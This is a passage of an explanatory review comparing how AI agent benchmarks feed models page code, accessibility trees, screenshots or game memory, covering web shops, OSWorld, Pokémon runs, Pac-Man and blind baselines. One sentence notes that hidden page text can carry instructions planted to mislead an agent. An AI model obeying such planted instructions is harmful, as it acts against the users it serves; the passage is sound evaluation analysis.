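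These results also date from July, and models have improved rapidly since. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), published in November by Playground, a company that ranks robot-control software, puts language models in the first two places, ahead of all systems designed specifically for robots. Current models may gain less from a compass or a cursor than Mythos Preview did, just as exact depth hardly helped the GPT-6 Astra agent on RoboDojo.

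## Page code versus screenshots in web and desktop tests

Every web page comes with code that describes its elements, such as a "Buy" button, and an agent running in the browser can often read that code. Page code is therefore not automatically privileged information, unlike a list of exact object positions in a kitchen, which no real kitchen provides. But the code doesn't describe the page completely, and some models do worse when they get more of it.

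### One button in four forms

An online shop might have a green "Buy" button that is 200 pixels wide and 40 high. A test can present this button to an agent in at least four ways.

| Form | What the agent receives | How the agent clicks |
|---|---|---|
| HTML | `<button id="b12" class="btn" type="submit">Buy</button>` | Names `b12` |
| Accessibility tree | `button "Buy" [ref=e12]` | Names `e12` |
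| Set-of-marks | A screenshot with a numbered box around the button | Names 12 |
| Pixels | A green rectangle with the word "Buy" on it | Gives a position, such as (1000, 660) |

The HTML gives the agent the exact label and anything else the developer wrote nearby. The same form may have a hidden field with the product's stock number. The code may also include another "Buy" button farther down the page and a discount offer that appears only after a click. An agent given only plain screenshots would have to scroll to find the other button and would never see the stock number. Hidden text can also contain instructions that someone planted to mislead the agent.

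The accessibility tree drops most of this but keeps the label and the role. Desktop versions often add the position of the top left corner and the size, as in `push-button Buy (900, 640) (200, 40)`. An agent can calculate the centre of the button, (1000, 660), from that line without looking at the screen.

Page code also lacks some things that are visible on the page. If the developer put a picture of a shopping trolley on a button and gave it no label, the tree may contain only the word `button`. A chart on a canvas, an area that a program paints pixel by pixel, may appear in the HTML as one empty element. Schiepanski and Piël point out that when a page embeds part of another company's site, such as a payment form, the browser displays it, but security rules stop the page's own scripts from reading the embedded part's code.

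The code can also differ from what is on the screen. *A11y-Compressor* (Takeshita, Kawada and colleagues, 2026) reproduces parts of an accessibility tree that includes a cookie notice. The notice's buttons, "No, thanks" and "Yes, I agree", are at the same level of the tree as the page behind them, so the agent can't tell that it has to answer the notice first. The tree also lists one "Read more" link twice, as a link and as plain text, and includes invisible elements. The survey *Efficient GUI Agents* (2026) describes DOMs and accessibility trees as compact but often incomplete, noisy or inconsistent with the displayed page.

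When a task depends on a picture, the page code may not contain the answer. The benchmark *VisualWebArena* (2024) concentrates on web tasks of this kind. *WindowsWorld* (2026), a test of work across several desktop programs, leaves out text-only agents because the code behind professional software is often incomplete.

### Full HTML or a short tree

Developers usually cut HTML down before a model reads it. In April 2026, *Read More, Think More* (Enomoto, Obara and colleagues) tested whether that still helps. It used 330 tasks from WorkArena, a set of office chores on the business platform ServiceNow, such as filling in forms, ordering items and sorting lists. At each step the agent received either the accessibility tree (about 6,700 tokens for GPT-5.1) or HTML with some styling information (about 56,700). The agent acted by naming an element's id in both conditions, so only the input changed.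 The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

| Model | Tree | HTML | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, high reasoning effort | 55.8 | 73.3 | +17.5 |
| GPT-5.1, low reasoning effort | 49.1 | 57.9 | +8.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.4 | 67.0 | +14.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, large reasoning budget | 45.5 | 56.7 | +11.2 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 39.7 | 32.1 | −7.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b, high reasoning effort | 46.7 | 38.8 | −7.9 |
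| gpt-oss-20b, high reasoning effort | 46.4 | 27.6 | −18.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 18.2 | 3.6 | −14.6 |

Enomoto and colleagues conclude that stronger models should get the HTML and weaker ones the tree. That is broadly right, but a model's score with the tree is not enough to tell which group it belongs to. For example, gpt-oss-20b scored one point higher than Gemini 2.5 Flash with the tree but 29 points lower with HTML. The models probably differ in how well they handle very long input, since gpt-oss-20b named far more nonexistent elements when given the HTML.

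Some of the gain from HTML came from its notation. The tree in the table is an indented outline, while the HTML has its usual tags. When the researchers wrote the tree with tags as well, GPT-5.1's advantage from HTML fell from 17.5 points to 13.3. When they wrote the HTML as an indented outline, Gemini's advantage fell from 11.2 points to 2.7. GPT-5.1 therefore gained mostly from the HTML's extra content, and Gemini mostly from its familiar tags.

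The improvements were also concentrated in a few kinds of task. Filtering lists accounted for 11.8 points of Claude's 14.6-point gain, with a net gain of 39 tasks out of 60. Such a large gain suggests that the tree left out something those tasks needed. The missing piece may have been the styling information, which shows when one element lies on top of another. With HTML, the models made fewer clicks that another element blocked. But nobody tested this by removing the styling, and all the tasks run on one company's platform.

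Adding a screenshot to the tree raised GPT-5.1's score by 3.9 points at high reasoning effort and Claude's by 1.2, too little to make up for the missing code.

### Rewriting the code for the model

For a smaller model, a carefully shortened tree can be better than a complete one. Takeshita and colleagues tested Qwen3-VL-32B on 358 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday work in desktop programs such as a spreadsheet, an email client and an image editor. The model solved 7.0% of the tasks from screenshots, 15.6% from the complete tree and 20.7% from a shortened, rewritten tree. A task counted as solved if at least one of two attempts succeeded.

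The rewriting software removes repeated and irrelevant elements, shortens long text, separates dialogs from the content behind them, and groups the remaining elements by area of the screen. It also lists the coordinates of each element's centre instead of its top left corner, since the centre is a safer place to click. The result is 22% as long as the original.

The improvement seems to come from combining a shorter list with facts that the model had to infer from the original tree. Length alone does not explain it. In a competing method, a small language model picks out the lines of the tree that seem relevant. This cut the input to about a third, but the success rate was 15.1%, slightly below that of the full tree. No single stage of the rewriting beat the full tree either.

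In one task on an airline's website, a privacy dialog covered the flight search form. Working from screenshots, the model identified the dialog but clicked in the wrong places. With the original tree, it tried to change the departure airport behind the dialog. With the rewritten tree, it first failed to close the dialog, then switched on the two required consents and got past it.

People decided much of what the rewritten tree would emphasise in advance, by studying 145 screens from nine kinds of program and writing rules for each. The designer makes the same kind of selection in a kitchen list that contains only the mug and the cupboard. The 20.7% is a fair estimate for an agent that uses the same rules on the same programs, but it may be too high for unfamiliar software.

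The DOM-pruning study by Schiepanski and Piël had already found that how a designer prunes the page code matters a great deal. They gave GPT-4o 52 page states from 18 web tasks and asked it which elements a user would need to interact with.

| Input | Correct |
|---|---|
| Plain screenshot | 0% |
| DOM, cut off after about 8,000 tokens | 38% |
| Text list of the marked elements, without the screenshot | 63% |
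| Marked screenshot with its text list | 65% |
| DOM flattened into a single sequence | 67% |
| Best pruned DOM | 73% |

Pruning throughout the page worked much better than truncating the DOM, which discarded whatever came late in the page. With fixed pruning settings, GPT-4o scored 71% to 73%, but only 65% to 67% when pruning removed nearly all of the nesting that shows which elements belong together. The 8-point lead over the marked screenshot amounts to only about four page states. The agent also never carried out a task in the test, and answers that included unnecessary elements were accepted, which favours a model that names many.

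Adding the marked screenshot to its text list raised the score by just two points, so GPT-4o probably relied mostly on the text. The 0% for plain screenshots is harder to interpret because the model had to answer with coordinates, whereas in the other conditions it could identify an element by number or by its place in the code. It may have recognised every correct button but failed to give precise enough coordinates for any of them.

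### What the agent sees and how it clicks

Many comparisons of page code with screenshots change the action format in this way, and that change can account for most of the gap. *ComponentBench* (Guan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence. It contains 2,910 short web tasks built around 97 kinds of page component, such as date pickers, sliders and sortable tables. People needed an average of 2.7 steps per task. The agents had up to 20 steps and worked under several conditions, three of which used the same harness. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved in those three.

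| Model | Tree and screenshot, clicks by number | Marked screenshot, clicks by number | Plain screenshot, clicks by position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.6 | 87.1 | 85.4 |
| GPT-5 mini | 83.1 | 78.5 | 48.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.5 | 77.0 | 83.8 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 79.1 | 74.7 | 77.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 77.7 | 73.5 | 63.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 77.0 | 54.4 | 50.5 |

GPT-5 mini lost 34 points between the tree and the plain screenshot. It lost only about 5 of those points when marked screenshots replaced the tree, and the other 30 when it no longer had the marks and had to give positions. It can read web pages from images, since it solved 78.5% of the tasks from marked screenshots. Qwen3-VL-235B shows the opposite pattern, losing 23 points without the tree and only 4 more without the marks, so it depended far more on the text.

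GPT-5.4 did best with plain screenshots, which beat the tree by only 2.3 points but marked screenshots by nearly 7. Guan and colleagues suggest that the numbered boxes clutter the image and add an unnecessary step for a model that can already aim its clicks well. Whether plain screenshots beat the tree also depends on how cluttered the page is, so a test builder could make either input look better for this model by choosing the pages. On uncluttered pages, GPT-5.4 solved 86.1% of the tasks from plain screenshots and 81.6% with the tree. On moderately cluttered pages, it solved 72.6% from plain screenshots and 82.3% with the tree.

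The marks help the agent aim and also show which elements are clickable, so the 30 points that GPT-5 mini lost without them can't all be attributed to aiming. A more complete experiment would add a condition in which the agent reads the tree but has to click by position.

Takeshita and colleagues did something close to this. In their examples, the model gives positions whatever input it receives, which can be much harder with a screenshot than with the tree. The tree lists each element's position, so the model can copy or calculate the numbers, but with a screenshot it has to estimate them.

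Results also depend on which commands the agent can use. Guan and colleagues ran their tasks in Browser-Use, a separate harness that supplies screenshots and DOM information and lets the model send up to four actions at a time. Every model they tested both with and without Browser-Use scored highest overall with it. But on drag-and-drop and similar tasks, the average success rate was 30% in Browser-Use, compared with 57% for plain screenshots and 72% for the tree, because Browser-Use's commands could not reproduce a real drag.

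In the opposite mismatch, an agent sees only a screenshot but has to act through the page code. *WebMall* (Peeters, Steiner and colleagues, 2025) has 91 shopping tasks across four simulated online shops. Typical tasks are to find every offer for a certain processor, or to find the cheapest offer for a product and buy it. The current version of the study tests GPT-5.4 and Qwen 3.6 Plus with the tree, a screenshot or both. The table gives completion rates as percentages.

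| Task group | GPT-5.4, tree / both / screenshot | Qwen 3.6 Plus, tree / both / screenshot |
|---|---|---|
| Search for a specific product | 69.3 / 52.3 / 64.4 | 51.5 / 39.4 / 0 |
| Search from a vague description | 64.4 / 50.6 / 35.8 | 38.3 / 28.6 / 0 |
| Search for the cheapest offer | 54.4 / 43.3 / 36.7 | 54.4 / 16.7 / 3.3 |
| Cart and checkout | 100 / 100 / 79.5 | 78.6 / 67.0 / 0 |
| Search and purchase | 62.5 / 75.0 / 25.0 | 75.0 / 12.5 / 0 |

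Peeters and colleagues conclude that screenshots cannot replace the structured information in the tree. Qwen's near-zero scores are weak support for that, because even with only a screenshot, the agent had to identify elements by their numbers in the page code. Qwen kept sending the same click to an element that was invisible or no longer there, until it ran out of steps or the harness stopped it. A model that saw the right button but did not know its number would fail in the same way.

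The mismatch may also explain why GPT-5.4 did so much worse with screenshots here than on Guan and colleagues' tasks, where it could click by position. But the tasks also differ. Comparing offers across four shops requires reading a lot of text, and a screenshot shows only the part of the page in view.

Adding a screenshot to the tree lowered GPT-5.4's score in all three kinds of search and raised it only in the search-and-purchase group, by one task. In the specific-product searches, GPT-5.4 did better with the screenshot alone than with both inputs. That group has only about two dozen tasks, so the difference could be due to chance.

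### OSWorld's record since 2024

Some of the best desktop agents in 2024 used page code, as one would expect if it were indispensable. Agent S running GPT-4o, which combined screenshots with the accessibility tree, scored 20.6% according to Codesota's *OSWorld* page. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using only screenshots, scored 14.9% according to LLM Stats' *OSWorld Screenshot-only* page, and 22% with more steps according to Codesota.

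The leading entries on OSWorld-Verified now work without the accessibility tree. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) reproduces the official results up to 7 August and records whether each agent used the tree and whether it could act by writing code. Intelligence Indeed's agent came first with 90.2%, with code but without the tree. Claude Fable 5 came second with 86.0% and used neither. Only two entries used the tree, both of them AutoGLM-OS runs from August 2025, which scored 46.3% and 47.3%.

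An updated AutoGLM-OS appeared a month later without the tree and scored 46.9% and 48.0% under the same step limits. This is the closest thing on the leaderboard to a paired comparison, and it suggests that the system no longer needed the tree. But the model had also changed, so a better model may have made up for a less helpful input.

The same problem affects the whole history, because the models changed far more than the input did between 2024 and 2026. Developers also trained models specifically to use computers from screenshots, and few teams have entered a strong recent model with the tree. The leaderboard shows that screenshots are now enough for a high score, but not what Claude Fable 5 would score with the tree.

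Other conditions changed as well:

- **Step limits.** Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 42.9% with 15 steps, 58.1% with 50 and 62.9% with 100.
- **Repeated attempts.** The agent S3 system with GPT-5 scored 62.6% with a single attempt and 69.9% with ten attempts per task.
- **The harness.** Steel.dev, which collects published scores, warns that Anthropic fixed its zoom tool and allowed more tokens per turn, so its newer results are not directly comparable with older ones.
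- **The benchmark.** XLANG Lab, which maintains OSWorld, released a corrected version in July 2025, described in *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025). Epoch AI commends the corrections but notes that they make comparisons over time less meaningful.

An agent labeled "no accessibility tree" may also have used more than pixels. If it can run code, it may open a spreadsheet file and read the cells as text, and it can finish some desktop tasks without looking at the screen. The 90.2% is therefore not a pure screenshot score, and the 86.0% is much closer to one.

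Acting through code doesn't always help outside the OSWorld benchmark. In *Computer Agent Arena* (2026), Wang, Wang and colleagues had people set their own tasks and choose between two agents' work. CoAct-1, which can write code, scored about 60% on OSWorld, compared with about 44% for Claude Sonnet 4. On users' own tasks, Claude completed 52.0% correctly and CoAct-1 41.8%, though CoAct-1's figure is based on only 110 votes. The researchers found that agents with extra tools often chose the wrong tool or misused it.

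Screenshot agents can score near 90% and still make visual or clicking errors. Epoch AI points out that most OSWorld tasks are simple by human standards. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) divided over 300 tasks into more than 2,800 subgoals and found that Claude Opus 5 achieved 75.7% of them, compared with its score of 83.4% on OSWorld. Faulty clicks were among the main kinds of failure across the models.

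The newer OSWorld 2.0 has a similar problem with comparisons. Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) gives GPT-5.5 a partial score of 46.7% with a tool that sends actions in batches, and Claude Opus 4.7 a score of 20.3% with the standard tool. Because the tools differ, these scores don't show how much of the gap comes from the models.

Web leaderboards have the same weakness. On *Online Mind2Web*, which uses live websites, GPT-5 scores 42.3% with one harness and 32.0% with another. The harnesses differ in several ways besides the input.

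### When page code inflates a score

Page code does not always raise scores. Full HTML nearly halved gpt-oss-20b's success rate compared with the tree, and GPT-5.4 did slightly better on Guan and colleagues' tasks without page code. Page code is more likely to help when the vision model is weaker or the page is cluttered. Across Guan and colleagues' models, 123 tasks were reliably solved with the tree but usually failed with plain screenshots, while 52 showed the reverse.

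But a higher score is inflated only when the test's page code is better than what the agent will get in real use. *HealthAdminBench* (2026), a test of administrative work in healthcare, gives agents a structured input that labels each control with a stable test identifier. *HealthAdminBench* acknowledges that real patient-record and insurance systems typically don't expose such identifiers, and treats the labels as an approximation of what accessibility software could provide. That may be fair for a well-built system but generous for a neglected one. Guan and colleagues instead removed all such identifiers from their pages while the agents worked.

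Test builders also disagree about which input should be standard. *OS-Omni* (2026) uses screenshots for all its main results because every platform can supply them, while trees may be incomplete or missing. *DSAgentBench* (2026), a test of data-science work on a desktop, uses screenshots with the tree because the combination makes clicking more precise. It requires the same actions whichever input an agent gets, while *RealGUINoise* (2026) lets each agent keep its own inputs and commands. The latter approach works for comparing complete products but can't show why one beats another.

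The choice of input also affects the grading of agents. *VeriCUA* (2026) describes an AI judge that explores an app or website to check whether another agent has finished its task. On websites, giving the judge accessibility trees as well as screenshots let it reach a verdict more often, with no change in accuracy. Trees alone were cheapest and produced the most verdicts, but they were less accurate. On Android, the judge could inspect the screen alone or also read files and the apps' stored data. The screen often didn't show whether an app had saved the change, so the stored data helped the judge recognise more of the successful runs without passing more failed ones.

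## Game state versus game screen in tests of language models

A person playing a video game sees only the screen, but test builders can give an AI agent much more information. They often run old console games in an emulator, software that imitates the console, which lets them read the console's memory as easily as take a screenshot. The memory contains the player's exact position, the map and the health of every character. Pokémon is the best-known case because several AI models have finished one of its games with very different amounts of help.

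### Finishing Pokémon with different help

In the early Pokémon games, the player explores towns and caves, trains creatures for battle and earns badges by beating gym leaders. A person needs about 25 hours to finish one of these games.

| Run | Main help besides the screenshot | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Pokémon Red, 2025 | Facts read from the game's memory, a navigation tool, a knowledge base and a second Claude as critic | Near the third gym after about 35,000 actions |
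| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Pokémon Blue, 2025 | Facts from memory, a grid over the picture, a text map, and copies of Gemini that plan routes and solve boulder puzzles | Finished in 406 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Pokémon Red, 2026 | Highlighted walkable squares, a zoom tool and saved screenshots | Finished |
| Claude Fable 5, Pokémon FireRed, 2026 | No maps, navigation aids or extra game data | Finished |

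The Claude runs began as a livestream by David Hershey of Anthropic. The blogger qingze's *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased* describes the basic harness that Hershey later published. The harness sends Claude a screenshot along with the player's coordinates, money, badges and team. It also copies dialogue as text from the game's memory, so Claude doesn't have to read the words on the screen.

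Joel Z, a software engineer unconnected with Google, built the Gemini harness and described it in *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025). The harness included a text map that filled in as Gemini explored. He defended the map by arguing that people build one in their heads and language models could not yet do so. That is a sensible reason to include a map in a product, but a test that supplies one does not measure whether the model can build its own. Joel Z also kept changing the harness during Gemini's first run, and once told Gemini that it had to talk to a certain character twice. He asked readers not to treat the project as a benchmark.

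Karten, Grigsby and colleagues (2026) report in *The PokeAgent Challenge* that GPT-5 finished a Pokémon game in 6,470 steps. They doubt that this number is comparable with those from other runs, since a step can be one button press or many. The same problem affects comparisons between Claude models. Opus 4.7 could queue longer sequences of presses than earlier ones, so its step count would have fallen even if it had played no better.

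"Finished the game" therefore describes a model together with its harness, though models now need less help from the harness. According to *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokemon*, written by followers of the streams, Gemini had also finished Pokémon Blue by spring 2026 without the text map, the ready-made route planner or the boulder-puzzle helper. It could still write its own Python scripts to find routes.

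### Did Claude need better eyesight?

Opus 4.6 reached Victory Road, a cave near the end of Pokémon Red, in about 30,000 steps and then was stuck there for months. To get through, the player has to push boulders onto switches in the floor. *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokemon* attributes the failure to vision. Opus 4.6 couldn't see the switches, but Opus 4.7 could, even without the new zoom tool, and it finished the game.

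A viewer who commented on the post disagreed, and attributed most of the failure to poor reasoning and a poor memory for images. In that viewer's account, Opus 4.6 often noticed that one tile looked different and sometimes suggested it might be a switch, but it usually dismissed the tile as an item or floor decoration and went back to pushing boulders at random. It once wrote down what a switch looked like, which helped with later puzzles until it deleted the note.

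Both explanations come from watching long single runs, so neither is certain. Reading the switch's position from the game's memory would not have distinguished between them. A line such as "switch at row 3, column 7" would have given the model both the tile's location and the information that the tile matters, fixing both suggested problems.

An earlier failure suggests that labels alone are not enough. Opus 4.5 spent about 50,000 steps in an office building because it needed a key card on the floor. The harness marked the card with a small text label showing that it was an item or a character, but Opus 4.5 usually overlooked the card. On the rare occasions when it noticed the card, it often took it for an unimportant character.

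### Playing from screenshots and from memory

Anthropic describes the Fable 5 run as using only raw screenshots. It published no harness code, step count or number of attempts, so qingze built a similar harness and tried to repeat the start of the run. On each turn, Fable 5 received one screenshot and its own notes, and could press buttons or rewrite the notes. The game kept running while the model processed each turn. Fable 5 won the first badge after 1,785 turns, which cost $65.40.

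Tests that give a language model only the game screen are less common than their descriptions suggest. Of nine open-source Pokémon harnesses that qingze examined, only one gave the model nothing but screenshots. Some that were advertised as screen-only also added coordinates from the game's memory to the prompt, and in one, the screenshot never reached the model.

But Fable 5 also had its memory of Pokémon, which the prompt told it to ignore. It still wrote down the details of an early errand, including the town to visit and the parcel to collect, 141 turns before it received the parcel. Later it recognised an opponent from his opening line of dialogue and tried to recall his team. Walkthroughs in the training data can provide some of the information that a map or guide in the harness would, even after the harness is removed.

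In *The Brave Wanderer*, qingze tested how much this helped by giving the same model and harness a fan-made Pokémon game released in January 2026, which is probably almost absent from the training data. The table compares the two runs after 2,000 turns each.

| | FireRed | Fan-made game |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent human playing time | 2.5 to 3 hours | 40 to 60 minutes |
| Uses of the word "blocked" in the model's own text | 264 | 905 |
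| Repeated conversations recorded | 6 | 34 |
| Cost | $73.50 | $113.44 |

In the fan-made game, Fable 5 faced a building and said it looked like a Pokémon Center, where players heal their team. Hours later, a character sent it to the Pokémon Center. Fable 5 had interpreted the image well enough, but it couldn't find its way back because it had not kept a usable map.

The threefold difference in progress is only a rough estimate of how much remembered walkthroughs help, because the fan-made game has harder mazes and each game was run only once. qingze proposes rearranging the official game's map, which would make the memorised routes wrong while keeping the graphics the same.

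### Jev and the list of choices

In September 2026, the developer Christian Mathiesen livestreamed a run of Pokémon Red played by Jev, a TypeSafe model that makes decisions and does not write text. Downing (2026), in *Developer says AI decision model Jev beat Pokémon Red*, reports that Jev finished the game in under a week by picking from lists of choices, and that Claude Opus 5 coached it through dead ends. The headline contrasts this with chatbots that had been stuck for months.

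*Jev is the 🐠 at the poker table* (backnotprop, 2026) describes a test of Jev in another game, poker. Jev received a structured description of the table, one question and a list of legal actions. A program had already worked out the betting odds and the strength of the hand, so Jev did no arithmetic. In a setup like this, the model needs a developer to decide which facts and options to include, and other software to carry out its choice.

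A description that gives the player's location removes the need to find it on the screen, and a list of choices takes care of much of the planning and all of the steering. Suppose the player in Pokémon has to walk 20 squares to a gym. A program that presses the four direction buttons at random has less than one chance in a trillion of following a given 20-step route. If it instead picks at random from a list of three choices, one of which is "walk to the gym", it succeeds a third of the time with no information about the game.

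The guide reduces the need to plan over longer periods. On Mathiesen's own page, *Jev Plays Pokémon Red*, a character from the game explains that Jev knew where to go next only because it had a guide. The line also advertises the product of Mathiesen's company, Frigade, which guides people through software, but it is still a frank account of how much Jev depended on help.

One livestreamed run can't show how much each kind of help contributed. Picking at random from the same lists of choices would show how far the lists alone could take a player. Running Jev without the guide would show what the guide added, and giving it the same description but only the console's buttons would show the value of the ready-made choices. Without such runs, Jev's success is weak evidence that it plays Pokémon better than the chatbots. Claude Opus 4.6 got stuck trying to push a boulder to an unmarked switch,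 a task that a well-written list of choices could remove.

### Tests that hold the harness fixed

Karten and colleagues built the PokéAgent Challenge because the public runs were hard to compare. They describe each system by how it represents the game's state, its tools, memory and feedback, and whether it was trained specifically for the game.

A speedrunning test for language models covers Pokémon Emerald up to the first gym. It gives the agent the game screen and a few facts about the player's team, such as health and level. It doesn't report items, moving obstacles or the state of puzzles, so the agent has to find those on the screen. Five models played with the same harness, which includes a program that finds routes. Gemini 3 Flash was the fastest, averaging about 2 hours 24 minutes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took between 6 hours 25 minutes and 20 hours 45 minutes. An average human player took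 1 hour 22 minutes. In the 2025 competition that led to this test, no frontier model made real progress without an elaborate harness.

The challenge also has a battle track, in which the software converts the game to text for language models. The text gives the models no unfair advantage over human opponents because it leaves out whatever the other player has not yet revealed. Recordings of past battles show what a spectator saw, so Karten and colleagues reconstructed each player's view before using the recordings as training data.

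BALROG, an older collection of games, tested models with a text description alone and with an image added, and several did worse with the image. The models could have ignored the image, so their lower scores suggest that it distracted or misled them.

Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Orak*, tested 15 language models on 12 commercial video games and also concluded that models gain too little from images. In most of these games, the text already does much of the work:

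| Game | What the text includes | What the model chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Super Mario | Positions and sizes of obstacles and enemies | How high to jump; Mario runs to the right by himself |
| Street Fighter III | Both fighters' health and the distance between them | Moves such as "move closer" or "high kick" |
| Pokémon Red | Location, team, belongings, battle state and on-screen text | Ready-made tools or single buttons |
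| Baba Is You | Coordinates of all tiles and the rules in force | One or more steps in any direction |

A picture can add very little when the text lists every obstacle, even for a model with perfect vision. A small gain from adding images is therefore weak evidence that a model sees badly. The Mario results would also be weak evidence of how well the model plays with a normal controller, because it never has to stop, turn back or decide when to run.

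Another benchmark, lmgame-Bench, gives models aids for perception and memory and uses standard prompts. It also checks whether models have seen the material in training, according to *SpeedrunBench* (Fujinuma, Kamahori and colleagues, 2026). Given qingze's two runs, that check matters as much as the choice of input.

### Only the screen

Some tests, such as VideoGameBench, give models no help with perception, only raw screenshots and the controls, in real time. According to qingze, the best models completed only 0.48% of the benchmark, and between 0% and 0.9% of Pokémon Crystal. Fable 5's first badge in FireRed is clearly a large advance, even allowing for the walkthroughs it remembered.

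*GameBoyWorlds* (Ashok, Shen and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach with shorter tasks. Agents see screen frames and press Game Boy buttons, with no other harness, in 500 tasks across 10 games. The tasks include navigation, combat and using objects. Agents can practise on a related game first, but they get no instructions, demonstrations or rewards. For longer play, the paper uses two fan-made Pokémon games. Frontier models could recall less than 30% of the steps needed to progress in them. Choosing games that models know little about guards against memorised routes better than telling a model to ignore them, as qingze's prompt did.

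Fujinuma and colleagues measure how quickly agents finish. In their online setting, the agent sees the current picture and chooses the next action or a short sequence of actions. The table shows how many frames agents needed to earn the first badge in Pokémon Blue. I converted the frames to playing time at the Game Boy's rate of about 60 per second.

| Player | Frames | Playing time |
|---|---|---|
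| Human record | about 40,435 | 11 minutes |
| Claude Opus 5 | 160,021 | 45 minutes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 283,474 | 79 minutes |
| Grok 4.6 | 477,140 | 133 minutes |

Kimi K3, a model with downloadable weights, got stuck much earlier. A test that recorded only whether the agent won the badge would have given the other three models the same score.

The benchmark also has two offline settings that need no images. In both, the agent writes or edits the full list of button presses for a run, and the software replays it and reports whether it reached the goal and how long it took. In Pokémon, agents started from Opus 5's online run, which took nearly four times as long as the record. After 200 rounds of editing, every model's run was still about that slow. Difficulty reading the screen therefore can't fully explain slow play in Pokémon, though the agents also had very little feedback.

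In one level of another game, starting from a slow run held agents back. GPT-5.6 Sol had produced the run by playing from the screen, and agents that edited it ended within 12% of its time. Five of six models were about four to five times faster when they wrote the list of presses from scratch.

### Perception, memory or decision in Pac-Man

When an agent loses a game, its score doesn't show what went wrong. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Where It Breaks*, split each turn of Pac-Man into three operations:

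zₜ = V(oₜ)

mₜ = U(mₜ₋₁, zₜ, eₜ)

aₜ = π(oₜ, mₜ, Cₜ)

Perception, V, turns the observation o into a reading z of where the walls, pellets and ghosts are. Memory, U, combines that reading with the previous memory m and feedback e from the last move. The decision rule, π, then chooses an action a, sometimes from a set of candidate routes C that the harness provides.

Suppose Pac-Man runs into a ghost. If the agent's perceived state, z, had the ghost in the wrong corridor, perception failed. If z was correct but the agent's memory, m, still had the ghost in its old position, memory failed. If both were correct and the agent turned towards the ghost anyway, it made a bad decision. A researcher can check z and m against the game's true state without showing that state to the agent.

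The experiments used a small model, Qwen3.5-9B. In text mazes, the software supplied the positions, available exits and recent moves, so the model didn't have to perceive or remember them itself. The untrained model still cleared none of 96 games. After training, it cleared 78 of 96 in mazes it hadn't trained on. But two versions of the trained model cleared none of 96 games on a harder set with different layouts and more pellets, so even with exact input, their skill did not carry over to those mazes.

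The researchers measured perception separately by having the model copy whole maps from screenshots. Training raised the share of perfect copies from 48% to 80%. One wrong square made a copy count as wrong, so the model read a higher share of individual squares correctly than these figures.

They then kept the trained model fixed and changed only how the harness carried out the model's choices. The harness used exact positions from the game to suggest routes and check them for danger, while the model saw screenshots and chose among the routes. The table shows how many of 64 games were cleared with three extra lives.

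| | Basic danger checks | Improved danger checks |
|---|---|---|
| Harness recalculates the route after each move | 40 | 59 |
| Harness keeps to the chosen route | 39 | 62 |

Better danger checks added 19 to 23 wins, while keeping to the route made little difference. The best version cleared 97% of games. That score would be misleading for an agent playing from the screen, because the harness had the ghosts' exact positions even though the model had to find them on the screen. All the games also used the same map.

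Harness changes can affect performance in games even without such access. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) let agents revise their own harness for each task. On ARC-AGI-3, this improved results by 80% over using the same budget for repeated attempts with a fixed harness.

### Seeing the opponent's cards

In Pokémon and Pac-Man, reading the game's memory makes the input easier to use and may also reveal hidden facts. Card games let researchers study the hidden facts separately. In Gin Rummy, each player holds ten cards and tries to arrange them into sets and runs without seeing the opponent's hand or the order of the remaining deck.

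In *A Gold-Standard Study of What Makes a Lightweight Game-Playing Agent Strong*, Kelidari, Haghi and Salmani (2026) tested two versions of a search program against a fixed, rule-based expert. The fair version dealt the unseen cards at random before each simulated game, and it never won more than 26% of its games, however many simulations it ran. The other version searched from the true state of the game, including the opponent's hand, and won 41% of its games with 10 simulations per move and 85% with 120.

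The 59-point gap between the best results comes from the hidden information, but it is larger than the information would be worth to a good player, because the fair search was weak. The best trained agent beat the expert in about 34% of games without seeing any hidden cards. The expert doesn't use hidden cards either, and it wins about half its games against a copy of itself. Compared with that level of play, seeing the cards gave the search an advantage of at most 35 points.

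Kelidari and colleagues also gave the opponent's hand to an agent that learned by playing, but its results did not improve. The search could use the hidden cards immediately because it simulated what would happen next, whereas this agent would have had to learn how to use them.

Jev also failed to use hidden cards in the poker test. It held a straight, and backnotprop told it that the opponent held a flush, which beats a straight. In all five runs, Jev answered that it was ahead and bet everything it had.

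## Tests with the camera taken away

A researcher can remove the camera images instead of adding exact information, then rerun the test to get a blind baseline. If the score barely changes, a high score on that test is not evidence that an agent can see.

In an early benchmark of questions about photographs, a model could correctly answer 87% of the questions beginning "Do you see a ..." without the photographs, by always saying yes (Jiang, Tan and colleagues, *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, 2026). The next version paired similar images to remove this shortcut.

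Blind scores need a correction for guessing. If a is a model's accuracy and c is the accuracy expected from guessing, the share of real performance that survives without images is

ρ = (a_blind − c) ÷ (a_image − c)

Suppose a model answers 50% of four-option questions correctly with images and 40% without. It keeps 80% of its raw score, but guessing would get 25%, so it keeps only 15 of its 25 points above chance, or 60%. In *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026), a small model tested without images kept 83% of its raw score on the BLINK benchmark and 85% on part of MathVerse. It kept only 27% and 66% of its points above chance, so the images mattered much more on BLINK.

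*MIRAGE* (2026) reports that four frontier models, including Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, kept about 70% to 80% of their accuracy on image benchmarks when the images were removed. The models could describe a picture they had never received and reason from the description. These figures aren't corrected for guessing, which accounts for part of them. Other benchmarks do require images. On *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a model scored 53.6% with images and 6.6% without. Some of its correct answers without images were luck, as when it said that a musician couldn't reach the conductor without standing up.

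### Driving plans without a camera
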